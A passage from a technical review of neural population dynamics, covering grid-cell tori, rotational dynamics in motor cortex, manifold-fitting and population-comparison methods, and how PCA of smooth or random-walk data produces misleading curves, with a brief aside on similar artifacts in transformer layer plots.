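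di Sarra and colleagues challenged this interpretation of the open-box data. They moved every recorded spike by a random amount of time and measured how much movement the torus could withstand. It disappeared once the standard deviation passed a critical value, which lay between 103 and 484 milliseconds depending on the module. The grid maps of individual cells hardly changed over this range. The rats ran at roughly 15 centimetres per second, so a shift of 300 milliseconds moves a spike by less than 5 centimetres on the map, while the spacing of these modules was between about 60 and 120 centimetres. Regular maps are therefore not enough for the method to find a torus in these data. It also needs the cells' spikes to be coordinated on a timescale of a few hundred milliseconds or less.

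The critical values are similar to the periods of two rhythms in the recordings, at about 8 and 4 cycles per second. di Sarra and colleagues therefore simulated 75 unconnected grid cells. Each cell fired at random, at a rate that depended on its grid map and the rat's recorded path. When a rhythm also raised and lowered all the rates together, the barcodes closely resembled the real ones, even when the researchers displaced the firing fields by 10% of the grid spacing. Without the rhythm, the torus was much weaker and varied widely between simulations.

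The preprocessing largely explains this. Like Gardner and colleagues, di Sarra and colleagues analysed only the moments with the highest total activity. If the cells share a rhythm, these moments fall at its peaks, when every cell's rate is high and the pattern across cells is clear. Without a rhythm, they are mostly moments when several cells happened to fire more than usual, so the selection favours noise. When di Sarra and colleagues chose moments at random instead, the torus became weaker in the real data and in the simulations with a rhythm, but stronger in the simulations without one.

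This also explains an apparent conflict with Kang and colleagues, who detected the two loops in about 80 noisy simulated cells without any shared rhythm. They chose moments that covered the whole cloud of points and used longer time windows. A torus therefore doesn't require a rhythm, but a rhythm makes it much easier to find in real recordings when researchers select the most active moments. Moving the spikes after the recording likewise tests what the analysis can detect, not how the circuit would respond to a disturbance.

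The simulation is still a good argument against treating the open-box barcode as evidence of recurrent wiring, because unconnected cells produced it. di Sarra and colleagues think their results fit feedforward models better, though they allow that an attractor might stabilise a grid pattern that other mechanisms create. They limit their conclusions to the open box. Their model assumes a shared lattice, which a theory of grid cells has to explain. It also takes the animal's position as an input, which doesn't change while a rat sleeps. Unconnected cells could keep their places on the torus during sleep only if another part of the brain sent them all the same changing position signal. An attractor upstream could do this, so the sleep data don't establish where the attractor is, and the same is true for the mouse's head-direction cells.

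### The same torus from different wiring

Even if grid cells are connected in an attractor, we can't tell from the torus how those connections are arranged. Benas and colleagues simulated a feedforward model in which 100 grid cells learn their maps from 225 inputs that resemble place cells. The connection from an input to a grid cell strengthens when both are active together. Inhibition and fatigue force the grid cells to take turns firing, which gives each one several evenly spaced fields. They then added fixed excitatory connections among the grid cells, arranged as a torus, a ring or an open line, and ran 100 simulations of each arrangement. In a fourth set of simulations, they left the grid cells unconnected to each other.

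With all three kinds of connection, the cells' lattices aligned and the population's states formed a torus, even when the wiring was only a ring or a line. With ring wiring, 82 of the 100 simulations had the exact counts of a torus, compared with 76 for toroidal wiring. Without connections, the cells' maps were less regular, their lattices did not align, and no torus appeared. The layout of the connections therefore did not determine the topology of the states. The spatial inputs supplied the second dimension that the ring and the line lacked.

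To recover the wiring, Benas and colleagues instead treated each cell as a point, with its firing rates at every place in the box as its coordinates, so that cells with similar maps lay close together. With ring wiring, 86 of the 100 simulations had the counts of a ring, and with line wiring, 97 had those of a single piece without loops. Toroidal wiring was harder to identify. Both loops usually appeared, but the cavity was missing in 69 simulations, and only 27 showed the full torus. The researchers suspect that 100 cells are too few points for this test.

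To support the idea of one-dimensional wiring, Benas and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice ran on a wheel in darkness and entorhinal activity cycled repeatedly, with each cycle lasting from tens of seconds to minutes. Those cycles involved the whole entorhinal population, whereas Hermansen and colleagues found two-dimensional tori in separate groups of cells, also in head-fixed mice in darkness. The ring model also has difficulty with sleep, because the second dimension of its torus comes from the spatial inputs. If those are absent or rearranged, a ring of connections would not obviously preserve the torus. Benas and colleagues did not simulate sleep, so the learned input connections might still preserve it.

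The fly experiments went further than the grid-cell studies discussed here, which relied on recordings and simulations. Kim and colleagues could use a laser to set a new heading in the fly's compass and see whether it lasted. An equivalent test in grid cells would move a module's activity to a new place on the torus, or push it off the surface, and measure how the activity changed afterward.

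## Low-dimensional dynamics in motor cortex

On the head-direction ring and the grid-cell torus, the population state represents the animal's heading or location and doesn't change until the animal turns or walks. Motor cortex, the region of cortex most directly involved in voluntary movement, by contrast has to produce activity that changes over time, because moving an arm requires muscle commands that vary over a few hundred milliseconds. The path of the population state therefore matters as much as its position.

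### From tuning to flow

Physiologists first studied motor cortex as they had studied visual cortex, by looking for tuning curves. As Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, studies found neurons that seemed to represent movement direction, speed, force, muscle activity or posture, often several at once. They also found that a neuron's tuning could change between tasks or even within a single movement.

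The alternative is to ask how the population state evolves. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, write the rule as

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the population state, u is the input from outside the population, and f gives the direction and speed at which the state moves. The flow is the set of arrows that f assigns to the points of state space, and the initial condition is the state from which activity starts. Vyas and colleagues use the example of a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. Releasing it from the left or the right produces different paths under the same f, and a push with a finger is an input. If the inputs are negligible, the system is autonomous, and the initial condition determines the rest of the path.

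Without input, activity on an ideal ring attractor stays where it is. During a movement, activity in motor cortex passes through each point only briefly, and its position determines where it goes next. Both kinds of manifold can attract nearby states. They can also have the same topology, because a limit cycle, a closed loop around which activity keeps circulating, is a ring too. Persistent homology would give the same barcode for a ring attractor and a limit cycle, which differ only in how activity moves along the loop.

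### Rotations during reaching

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, looked for such motion in monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue, and then reached for it, in some tasks by curving around barriers. The researchers had nine data sets from four monkeys, each with between 27 and 108 different reaches. They analysed each data set in four steps:

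1. Average each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of the same reach, and take 200 milliseconds from the start of the rapid change that precedes movement.
2. At each moment, subtract the neuron's average over all reaches, which leaves only the differences between reaches.
3. Keep the first six principal components.
4. Estimate the state's velocity from successive points, and find the matrix M that best satisfies dx/dt = Mx, on the condition that M is skew-symmetric.

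Flipping a skew-symmetric matrix across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, an example is

dx₁/dt = −10 x₂

dx₂/dt = 10 x₁

with time in seconds. The matrix has zeros on the diagonal and −10 and 10 off it. At the point (1, 0) the velocity is (0, 10), and at (0, 1) it is (−10, 0). The velocity is always at right angles to the line from the origin, so the state neither approaches the origin nor moves away from it. It travels around a circle with a period of 2π/10, or 0.63 seconds, and covers about 115 degrees in 200 milliseconds. The matrix has eigenvalues 10i and −10i, whose size is the speed of rotation in radians per second.

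A skew-symmetric matrix in six dimensions describes rotations in three mutually perpendicular planes, each with its own speed. Churchland and colleagues' method, jPCA, fits such a matrix to the data and displays the plane with the fastest rotation first. Because jPCA fits only rotations, it will return one for any data, so the evidence for rotation is how well it fits. In the neural data, the skew-symmetric matrix fitted nearly as well as the best unconstrained matrix, although it has 15 free entries rather than 36.

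The neural state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when reaches went in opposite directions or curved opposite ways. Its position at the end of preparation set the size and phase of the rotation. The first rotational plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Two or three rotational planes together accounted for 50 to 70%.

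Rotation requires two patterns of activity about a quarter of a cycle apart, and neurons can fire in complicated ways without producing such a pair. Churchland and colleagues simulated one population of neurons tuned to hand velocity and another that responded to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population's activity rotated consistently, nor did the recorded activity of the arm muscles.

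In the two monkeys that reached at instructed speeds, rotations were slightly slower for fast reaches than for slow ones (8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey, 12.2 against 13.5 in the other), but they had a larger amplitude. This is hard to explain with velocity tuning, because activity that simply followed the hand should rotate faster during faster reaches. It fits a circuit whose dynamics are the same at both speeds and only the starting state differs.

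Muscle activity can still be built from rotations. Churchland and colleagues reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding a fast and a slow rotation whose frequencies stayed fixed across reaches. The sum correlated with the recorded activity at 0.97 to 0.99. But the model had five free parameters for every reach (two amplitudes, two phases and an offset), which is a lot for a short, smooth signal. The fit therefore shows only that cortex could drive muscles this way.

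### Preparing without moving

Motor cortex is active for hundreds of milliseconds before a planned movement, while the arm stays still. *Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) contrasts two explanations. Preparatory activity might be a weaker version of movement activity that stays below some threshold, or it might set the initial condition for the dynamics that produce the movement. The first explanation suggests that a neuron's preferred reach should be the same before and during movement. In the recordings, the correlation between the two preferences averaged close to zero.

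If preparatory activity isn't just weak, something else must keep it from moving the arm. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' rates, x₁ + x₂. If one neuron goes from 20 to 30 spikes per second while the other drops from 20 to 10, the sum is still 40 and the muscle's activity doesn't change. The direction (1, −1) in state space is called output-null, while (1, 1), which changes the sum, is output-potent. If the muscles receive Wx, where W is a table of weights, the output-null directions are those that W maps to zero. With 100 neurons and 10 muscles, at least 90 dimensions are output-null.

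Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in monkeys in *Cortical activity in the null space*. They estimated the weights from the relation between neural and muscle activity during movement, then applied them to neural activity from the preparatory period. Most of the preparatory changes cancelled out. Cortical activity can therefore reach the right starting point without sending a command, and the later dynamics carry it into output-potent dimensions. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null activity as essential to the computation even though it doesn't drive movement directly.

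Other motor areas may rely on this less. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* examined a frontal area that controls smooth eye movements. Neurons there that responded more strongly during preparation also tended to respond more strongly during movement, with correlations of 0.55 in one monkey and 0.17 in the other. This result is closer to the threshold explanation, at least in the first monkey.

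### Tangling

An autonomous circuit cannot follow a path that crosses itself, because the state at the crossing would have to lead to two different futures, and the rule f gives each state only one. Near-crossings are also risky, because a little noise can push the state from one part of the path to the other.

Russo and colleagues (2018), in *Motor cortex embeds muscle-like commands in an untangled population response*, measured this risk with a quantity they called tangling:

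Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

The dots denote velocities, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when two moments have similar states but different velocities. For the circle above, the difference in velocity between any two points is ten times the distance between them, so Q never exceeds 100. The figure of eight with x₁ = cos 10t and x₂ = sin 20t crosses itself at the origin, with velocity (−10, −20) on one pass and (10, −20) on the other. With ε = 0.1, Q for these two moments is 400/0.1, or 4,000. If a third dimension separates the two passes by 2 units and leaves these velocities unchanged, Q for the same pair falls to about 98.

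Russo and colleagues recorded monkeys turning a hand pedal and found much lower tangling in motor cortex than in the muscles. Tangling isn't a problem for muscles because the nervous system drives them from outside. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies for generating muscle activity* found that the main neural trajectories were roughly elliptical at every pedalling speed, while the shape of the muscle trajectories varied.

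A noise-resistant pattern generator needs low tangling, but finding low tangling in a brain area doesn't show that the area generates the pattern. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* found low tangling in both hemispheres while monkeys pedalled with one arm. It is unknown whether the hemisphere that doesn't drive that arm helps generate the pattern.

### The same dynamics months later

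A decoder, a program that estimates movement from neural activity, gradually fails if it is trained on only one day's recordings, because an implanted electrode array picks up different neurons over time. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego and colleagues (2020) recorded neural activity for up to two years in monkeys making the same reaches. They reduced each day's activity to a few latent variables, the coordinates of the state in a low-dimensional subspace, and aligned the days with canonical correlation analysis, which a later section explains. The aligned trajectories stayed similar even though the recorded neurons changed. Decoders that used these trajectories continued to work, while fixed decoders that used the neurons directly got much worse.

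*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie et al., 2023) extended the comparison to different individuals. After alignment, trajectories were similar across monkeys and across mice, and a decoder trained on one animal could estimate another's movements. The decoding also worked for movements that monkeys were planning but had not begun.

Alignment looks for the best match between two data sets, so it will always find some similarity. Animals doing the same thing should also share some activity, whatever their circuits. Safaie and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether similar behaviour is enough to produce similar dynamics. They found that it was necessary but not sufficient, since networks could behave alike with different internal activity. Shared behaviour alone therefore does not explain the similarity between animals. But the study compared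 trajectories from the same task, and two systems can share a trajectory and still respond differently when pushed away from it.

### Sequences and smooth data

Rotations can also appear without the kind of dynamics Churchland and colleagues proposed, if neurons simply fire in a consistent order. Suppose that two unconnected neurons each fire a single burst, and that neuron 2 peaks 50 milliseconds after neuron 1. With neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, the state moves right, then up, then left and back down, tracing an anticlockwise loop. If the opposite reach reverses the sign of both responses, the state still loops anticlockwise.

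*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* (2016) examined this problem by simulating 200 velocity-tuned neurons. Churchland and colleagues had given all their simulated neurons the same delay relative to the hand, but here the delays varied with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, which was enough to produce rotations. Like the shifted tuning curves of the head-direction ring, time-shifted copies of one signal have principal components that resemble sine waves, even if no single neuron oscillates. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) found strong rotations in artificial networks trained on a decision task and supported an earlier argument that rotation is a by-product of sequential firing.

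The 2016 study nevertheless favoured a dynamical system. It reassigned each neuron's responses among the reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. This weakened the rotations in the recorded data but barely changed those in the velocity-tuned model, so the real rotations depend on how activity differs from one reach to another.

Smoothness alone also produces part of the fit. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) generated random data with the same covariances across time, neurons and conditions as the activity of a simulated network. A skew-symmetric matrix explained a median of 27% of the variance in the velocity of these random data, compared with 55% for the network. Roughly half the fit could therefore come from smooth responses and broad tuning. The rotational fit was also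 significantly better for their recordings from monkeys' motor cortex than for matched random data.

Averaged responses make it hard to tell whether a dynamical rule explains more than smoothness does. In *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces*, Kao, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2015) predicted single-trial activity 15 milliseconds ahead. Smoothing the recent activity captured 22% and 25% of the variance in two monkeys, while a linear dynamical model with 20 latent variables captured 31% and 29%. In a brain-machine interface, where neural activity moves a cursor directly, the dynamical model also raised the rate of information transfer by 31% and 83% over the best decoder that used smoothing. The dynamics therefore carry information that smoothing misses, though the gain in prediction is modest. The model allowed any linear dynamics, so its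 success doesn't depend on rotations.

### A loop through the arm

Even if the dynamics are real, motor cortex may not generate them. Kalidindi and colleagues trained an artificial network to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network received feedback from the joints and muscles after a 50-millisecond delay. It learned to reach for targets and, in a separate task, to return the arm to its place after a sudden load. Its activity rotated in both tasks.

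They then removed all the recurrent connections and trained the network again. Without them, its units could produce changing activity only in response to changing input. The rotations remained. The skew-symmetric matrix explained 43% of the variance in velocity in the posture task and 46% in reaching, both significantly more than in matched random data. (The fit of the unconstrained matrix, at 54% and 56%, was not significantly better than chance, so the evidence for linear dynamics in general was weaker.)

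The network's activity rotated because its input rotated. When a load displaces the arm and the arm swings back, joint angle and angular velocity trace a loop, as they do for a pendulum. In monkeys performing the posture task, Kalidindi and colleagues found rotations in the joints' movements and in the somatosensory and parietal cortex, which process touch and body position. The rotational fit was 49% in these areas, compared with 41% in motor cortex. Somatosensory activity also rotated during reaching. The rotations also depend on the task, since the rotational fit fell to 13% when the simulated arm had to follow a target at constant speed without stopping.

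Churchland and colleagues point out that feedback from the moving arm can't explain the early part of the rotation in reaching, because the neural state moves for about 150 milliseconds before the hand does. That early part could still come from other brain areas, and they had already allowed that the circuit might include the spinal cord and subcortical regions. Kalidindi and colleagues likewise don't rule out recurrent connections within motor cortex, but their result means that we can't infer a pattern generator in motor cortex from a rotation there. Mathematically, their network without recurrence is still part of a dynamical system, but the loop runs through the arm.

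Rotations aren't universal in motor cortex either. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* applied jPCA to reaching and grasping, using the 700-millisecond window in which rotation was strongest. Kalidindi and colleagues cite grasping as a case where rotations appear to be absent.

### Sparse trajectories

Low tangling also conflicts with the picture of motor activity as a cloud in a flat subspace of about ten dimensions, because paths for different movements have to spread into additional dimensions to avoid crossing. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues, 2023) argues that the subspace is large but mostly empty. Activity stays near a limited set of trajectories, and trajectories that pass close to each other run in similar directions.

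The pedalling task illustrates the difference. The loops for forward and backward pedalling are separate, although they appear to cross when plotted in a well-chosen pair of dimensions. Each loop surrounds a region that stays empty even when the monkey is still. In a flat subspace, the state halfway between two distant, common states should be fairly common too, but on these loops it may never occur. Neural states can also be far apart at two moments when the arm is doing nearly the same thing, so no fixed direction in state space reliably corresponds to hand velocity.

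Perkins and colleagues built a decoder called MINT on these assumptions. It stores trajectories from training data, each paired with the movement that accompanied it. As new spikes arrive, it calculates how likely they are at points along the stored trajectories, then interpolates between good matches to estimate the movement. They tested it on nine data sets from motor, sensory and cognitive tasks. In every comparison, MINT outperformed the other methods that make explicit assumptions about neural activity. It also outperformed expressive methods, such as neural networks, that can learn the structure from the data, in 37 of 42 comparisons.

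These better decoding results are indirect evidence about geometry, because a decoder that stores trajectories has an advantage when test movements resemble training movements, as they often do in laboratory tasks. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that generalising to a new task may be difficult or impossible if it uses a different part of state space, and they found this limit in both MINT and a more traditional decoder. The pedalling recordings support their view more firmly because the empty regions and separated paths are directly visible, but they cover a narrower range of behaviour.

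### When the state stops moving

Most of these experiments used movements that last less than a second or repeat in a cycle. Yin and colleagues studied longer movements in two people who had lost control of their hands through spinal cord injuries. The participants moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface by attempting to push a small joystick. When the cursor was fast, it reached its target in an average of 0.43 seconds for one participant and 0.79 seconds for the other. The same distance took about two seconds when the researchers made the cursor less responsive.

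In both conditions, the neural state changed quickly at the start, from similar initial states for a given direction. During the long movements, it then slowed by about 92%, close to its speed between trials, while the cursor kept moving. The neurons remained active, and their activity was far from its state before the movement and still indicated the direction of the target. The population held this nearly constant state for more than a second, as an attractor network would.

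Yin and colleagues attribute the difference between short and long movements to input from outside motor cortex. In an autonomous system, the same initial condition has to lead to the same trajectory, whatever the movement's duration. The pause alone is weaker evidence of input, because some autonomous systems could also hold a different resting state for each direction. A linear system, dx/dt = Ax + b, usually has only one resting state, but it could have many if A had eigenvalues of zero, which would make it a continuous attractor. A nonlinear network could have a separate stable state for each direction. Ending the pause when the cursor arrives is harder to explain without input, because the participant has to see that the cursor has reached the target.

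The participants received no sensation from a moving arm, and the researchers partly assisted the fast cursor movements, so natural reaches may differ. A rapid reach may depend mainly on its initial condition, while a slow movement under visual control depends on continuing input. The equation of Vyas and colleagues covers both because it includes the input u. The long movements cast doubt on the assumption that u is negligible once a movement has begun.

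## Fitting curved coordinates and comparing populations

Most tools for analysing neural manifolds, including jPCA and alignment, return some result for any data. To interpret that result, we need to know what the method preserves and what it would produce from data with no structure. We also need to know whether the method shows where a state lies on the manifold, where the state goes next, or whether two populations share a structure.

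### Coordinates on a curved surface

PCA uses only variances and covariances, so very different clouds of points can have the same components. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) give three examples with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. The drawing is a single curved line, so one coordinate is enough to locate any point on it. PCA misses that coordinate, but they note that a method called Isomap would find it.

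Isomap preserves distances along the data. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and takes the shortest path through the links as the distance between any two points. It then places the points in a flat space so that straight-line distances match these path lengths as closely as possible. The ends of a half circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve, so Isomap lays the half circle out as a line about 3.14 long. Isomap is vulnerable to false links, which join parts of the data that are far apart along the curve. If a circle of radius 1 has a gap of 0.3 and one stray point bridges it, the distance between the two ends falls from about 6 to 0.3.

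UMAP preserves neighbourhoods instead. It also links each point to its neighbours, but it weights each link by how close the two points are relative to the local spacing of the data. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions by pulling strongly linked pairs together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. Because UMAP rescales distances locally, a densely sampled region takes up more of the plot than it should. If a mouse spends most of its time facing north, the northern part of the ring will look too long. The sizes of clusters in a UMAP plot and the gaps between them are also unreliable guides to distances in state space.

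If researchers already know the topology, they can fit a curve that has it. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues did this for mouse head-direction cells, after persistent homology had found one loop. Their method places a few knots among the data points, joins them with a smooth closed curve (a spline), and adjusts the knots to bring the curve closer to the points. Each state then gets the coordinate of the nearest place on the curve. This coordinate measures distance along the curve in state space, which need not be proportional to degrees of heading. Where the population's activity changes quickly with heading, one degree takes up more of the curve.

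CEBRA (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) uses contrastive learning to train a neural network that maps each short stretch of activity to a point. For each reference moment, the algorithm draws a positive example, which should land nearby, and many negative examples, which should land further away. Depending on the version, the positive examples can be moments close in time or moments with similar behaviour, such as the same position in a room, even if they are minutes apart. The choice of examples determines which similarity the map preserves.

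### Estimating the flow

None of these coordinates says how activity moves, so none can tell a ring attractor from a limit cycle.

LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems; Pandarinath et al., 2018) estimates the flow by training a recurrent network, the generator, to reproduce the recorded spikes. An encoder network reads the spikes from one trial and produces the generator's initial state. The generator runs forward from that state, and weighted sums of its activity give each neuron's firing rate. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded spikes under these rates. Because every trial uses the same generator, LFADS preserves the activity that a shared dynamical rule can explain and discards much of the rest as noise.

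LFADS has an optional controller that adds inputs during the trial, like the u in Vyas and colleagues' equation. The same trajectory can then come from strong internal dynamics with little input or from weak internal dynamics with a lot of input. Often we can't tell which is right from the fit alone, so LFADS does not resolve the argument about whether motor cortex generates its own patterns.

MARBLE, a 2025 method from Gosztolai and colleagues, represents neural activity by its local flow. It links neighbouring states, estimates each state's velocity from the next state in time, and measures how velocities vary within each neighbourhood. A contrastively trained network then maps neighbourhoods with similar flow to nearby points. Researchers can compare two recordings by the distributions of these points, even when the original states lie in different parts of state space. MARBLE would separate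 a ring attractor at rest from a limit cycle, because velocity is near zero only in the ring attractor. Like any estimate from recordings alone, it describes only the regions that activity visited.

### Comparing two populations

Two recordings seldom contain the same neurons, so we can't compare them neuron by neuron. Each comparison method instead ignores some differences between the recordings. The methods below require both populations to respond to the same stimuli or be recorded over the same sequence of time points.

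Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first population's activity and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Procrustes alignment rotates one cloud of points, reflecting and rescaling it if necessary, to bring it as close as possible to the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching the axes altogether. For each population it tabulates how different the responses to every pair of stimuli are, and then correlates the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities instead. If X and Y hold the two populations' responses, with a row for each stimulus and each neuron's mean removed, the linear version is

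CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Cells A and B traced a circle, which became an ellipse when B's response halved. This example shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Method | Differences it ignores | Circle against ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Shifts and any invertible linear change, including stretching | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size | 0.95 |
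| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size | 0.86 |
| RSA with squared distances | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size | 0.81 |

The scores are on different scales, so 0.86 and 0.95 can't be compared directly, but only CCA treats the two shapes as identical. That is appropriate for testing whether a downstream neuron with freely chosen weights could read out the same variables, but not for measuring how easily noise confuses east with west.

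CCA also finds perfect correlations in noise when there are too many neurons for the number of moments recorded. If we record 100 neurons from each of two unrelated populations at 150 moments, each population's activity spans 100 of the 149 dimensions left after subtracting the means. The two spans must share at least 51 dimensions, so CCA will give at least 51 correlations of exactly 1. Reducing each recording to a few components first, as Gallego and colleagues did when they aligned motor cortex activity across days, avoids this problem.

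### Smooth curves from independent random walks

Reducing the data first introduces another problem. Suppose we record 10,000 neurons for 1,000 time steps, and each neuron's rate follows its own random walk, rising or falling by a random amount at every step. The neurons are unconnected and share no input. We might expect a PCA plot of their activity to be a tangle.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the plot is a smooth curve. When there are many more dimensions than steps, the state's position along the kth component follows a cosine with k half-cycles, and that component's share of the variance is

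6 / (π²k²)

The first component has 61% of the variance and the first two have 76%. The participation ratio is 2.5, although there are 10,000 independent neurons. If the first coordinate starts at 1, the first three change as follows:

| Share of recording elapsed | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
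| 3/4 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

Plotting the second component against the first gives the parabola y = x² − ½, with its turning point halfway through the recording. A reader could easily interpret the first component as steady progress through a task and the second as a process that peaks in the middle.

The curve is smooth because chance averages out across neurons. Each neuron's rate changes unpredictably, but the squared distance between any two population states sums the squared changes of all 10,000 neurons, so it is almost exactly proportional to the time between them. PCA's plot depends only on these distances, so every such recording gives nearly the same picture. Most of the variance is in the slowest changes, and the slowest wave that fits in the recording is half a cosine cycle.

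The comparison methods fail in the same way. A second, unrelated population of random walks would have nearly the same distances between moments. Procrustes, RSA, CKA and CCA on the leading components would all give scores close to 1, even though the populations have nothing in common except the passage of time.

Firing rates stay within a limited range. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed random walks pulled back towards a resting value, and found that the components are still sinusoidal but the early ones share the variance more evenly. The effect is therefore strongest when a recording is short compared with the time over which activity stays correlated.

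Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* describes the problem for neuroscience. As Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on it, oscillating components appear whenever signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of each other. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives the case of shifts. If neuron i responds with a bump z(t) that arrives early by a small time τᵢ, its response is approximately

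aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

Without the shifts, the population would move along a single line. The shifts add a second component, which has the shape of the bump's slope. For a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and shifts with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the second component has about a tenth of the variance of the first. Such shifts are hard to avoid when researchers pool neurons from different sessions. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* plots the first two components for simulated neurons of this kind, and the resulting curve is a horseshoe.

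The argument applies to any ordered sequence, not just one ordered in time, if neighbouring items have similar representations and distant items have different ones. The items could be positions along a track, as represented in a mouse's brain, or successive years or numbers, as represented in a language model. A transformer's layers also form such a sequence, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post, simulates walks of 250 points and finds that the smooth shape is clear with 500 dimensions, which is small for a language model. The post mentions layer-by-layer plots that people had interpreted as showing one behaviour that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers.

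An arc can still be meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to small transformers at successive stages of training and found turning points in the curves. The paper treats them as real only because the models' error on unfamiliar tasks also reached a turning point at the same stage. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) looked for structure that smoothness could not produce. In a network trained on nuclear physics data, the representations of proton numbers separated by whether the number was odd or even, so neighbouring numbers fell into different groups.

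### Controls for smoothness

The usual control is surrogate data, an artificial data set that keeps some properties of the recording and removes the one being tested. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) argues that no surrogate is best for every purpose, because each defines a different null hypothesis.

Shuffling each neuron's time points separately destroys smoothness as well as any coordination between neurons. The first component of the shuffled walks would explain well under 1% of the variance, so the 61% in the original would look highly significant, even though the test would have detected only that the rates change slowly.

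Gardner and colleagues instead used random time shifts when they tested the grid-cell torus. *CANNs* (2026), which describes software for studying continuous attractor networks, also shifts each neuron's record, moving the part that runs past the end to the start. This circular shift suits steady activity, but a random walk usually ends far from where it began, so joining its ends creates a jump. For the 10,000 walks, the first two components of the shifted data would trace a closed circle and account for 61% of the variance, compared with 76% in the original data. Because the surrogates would differ little from one another, the test would wrongly indicate shared structure.

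*Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) describes another method, which keeps the strength of each frequency in a signal but scrambles its phase. If we scramble each neuron's phases independently, the walks again give 61%. A suitable control would simulate new independent walks with the same step sizes, which would reproduce the 76%. The choice of surrogate has also shaped the debate over rotations in motor cortex. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts that the first shuffling tests failed to separate rotational dynamics from a tuning model, so researchers devised more elaborate ones.

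Researchers can also check a method by predicting held-out data, but the usefulness of this second check depends on what they hold out. If they fit the components on every other time step of the random walks and test on the steps in between, the first two cosines will still explain about 76% of the variance, because each test point lies between two training points. Holding out a long continuous block or whole trials removes this advantage, so a method that has found only smoothness will predict poorly.

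Researchers can also test a method on simulated data whose structure they know. *A Dynamical Microscope for Multivariate Oscillatory Signals* (2026) did this with a network of oscillators whose connections switched between patterns. Its method recovered the differences in dynamics even when the states overlapped. The speed of the trajectories separated the patterns well, but some other measures, such as how much the paths wound, did not track the changes in connections. Success on a simulation shows that a method can find a structure that is present, but researchers also need to run it on simulations without that structure to check that it doesn't invent one.

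Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems if the methods share an assumption. PCA, Isomap and a version of CEBRA trained on time would all arrange the random walks in temporal order, because all three use the similarity of neighbouring moments. A circular coordinate fitted to the states alone is better evidence if it matches a heading that was not used in the fit.

### When the labels make the ring

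Methods that use behaviour labels can create the structure they are meant to find. Suppose 1,000 neurons fire at random for 1,000 moments, and we assign each moment an arbitrary heading θ. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity has one weight per neuron, and so as many weights as moments. We can therefore choose weights that make one sum equal cos θ exactly and another equal sin θ. Plotting one sum against the other gives a perfect ring with the headings in order. Applying the same weights to new moments gives a shapeless cloud, so testing on held-out data shows that the fitting created the ring.

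A curve fitted by CEBRA can hold up on held-out data and still differ in shape from the curve formed by the population's own states. For example, if a population encodes both the animal's heading and how many full turns it has made, its states lie along a spiral that never closes, like a coiled spring. If CEBRA's positive examples are moments with the same heading, training will pull the coils together into a ring, and the ring will also appear in new data. The ring is evidence that the population carries information about heading, but not that its own states form a loop. Dyer and Kording warn more generally that the choice of positive and negative examples affects contrastive methods.

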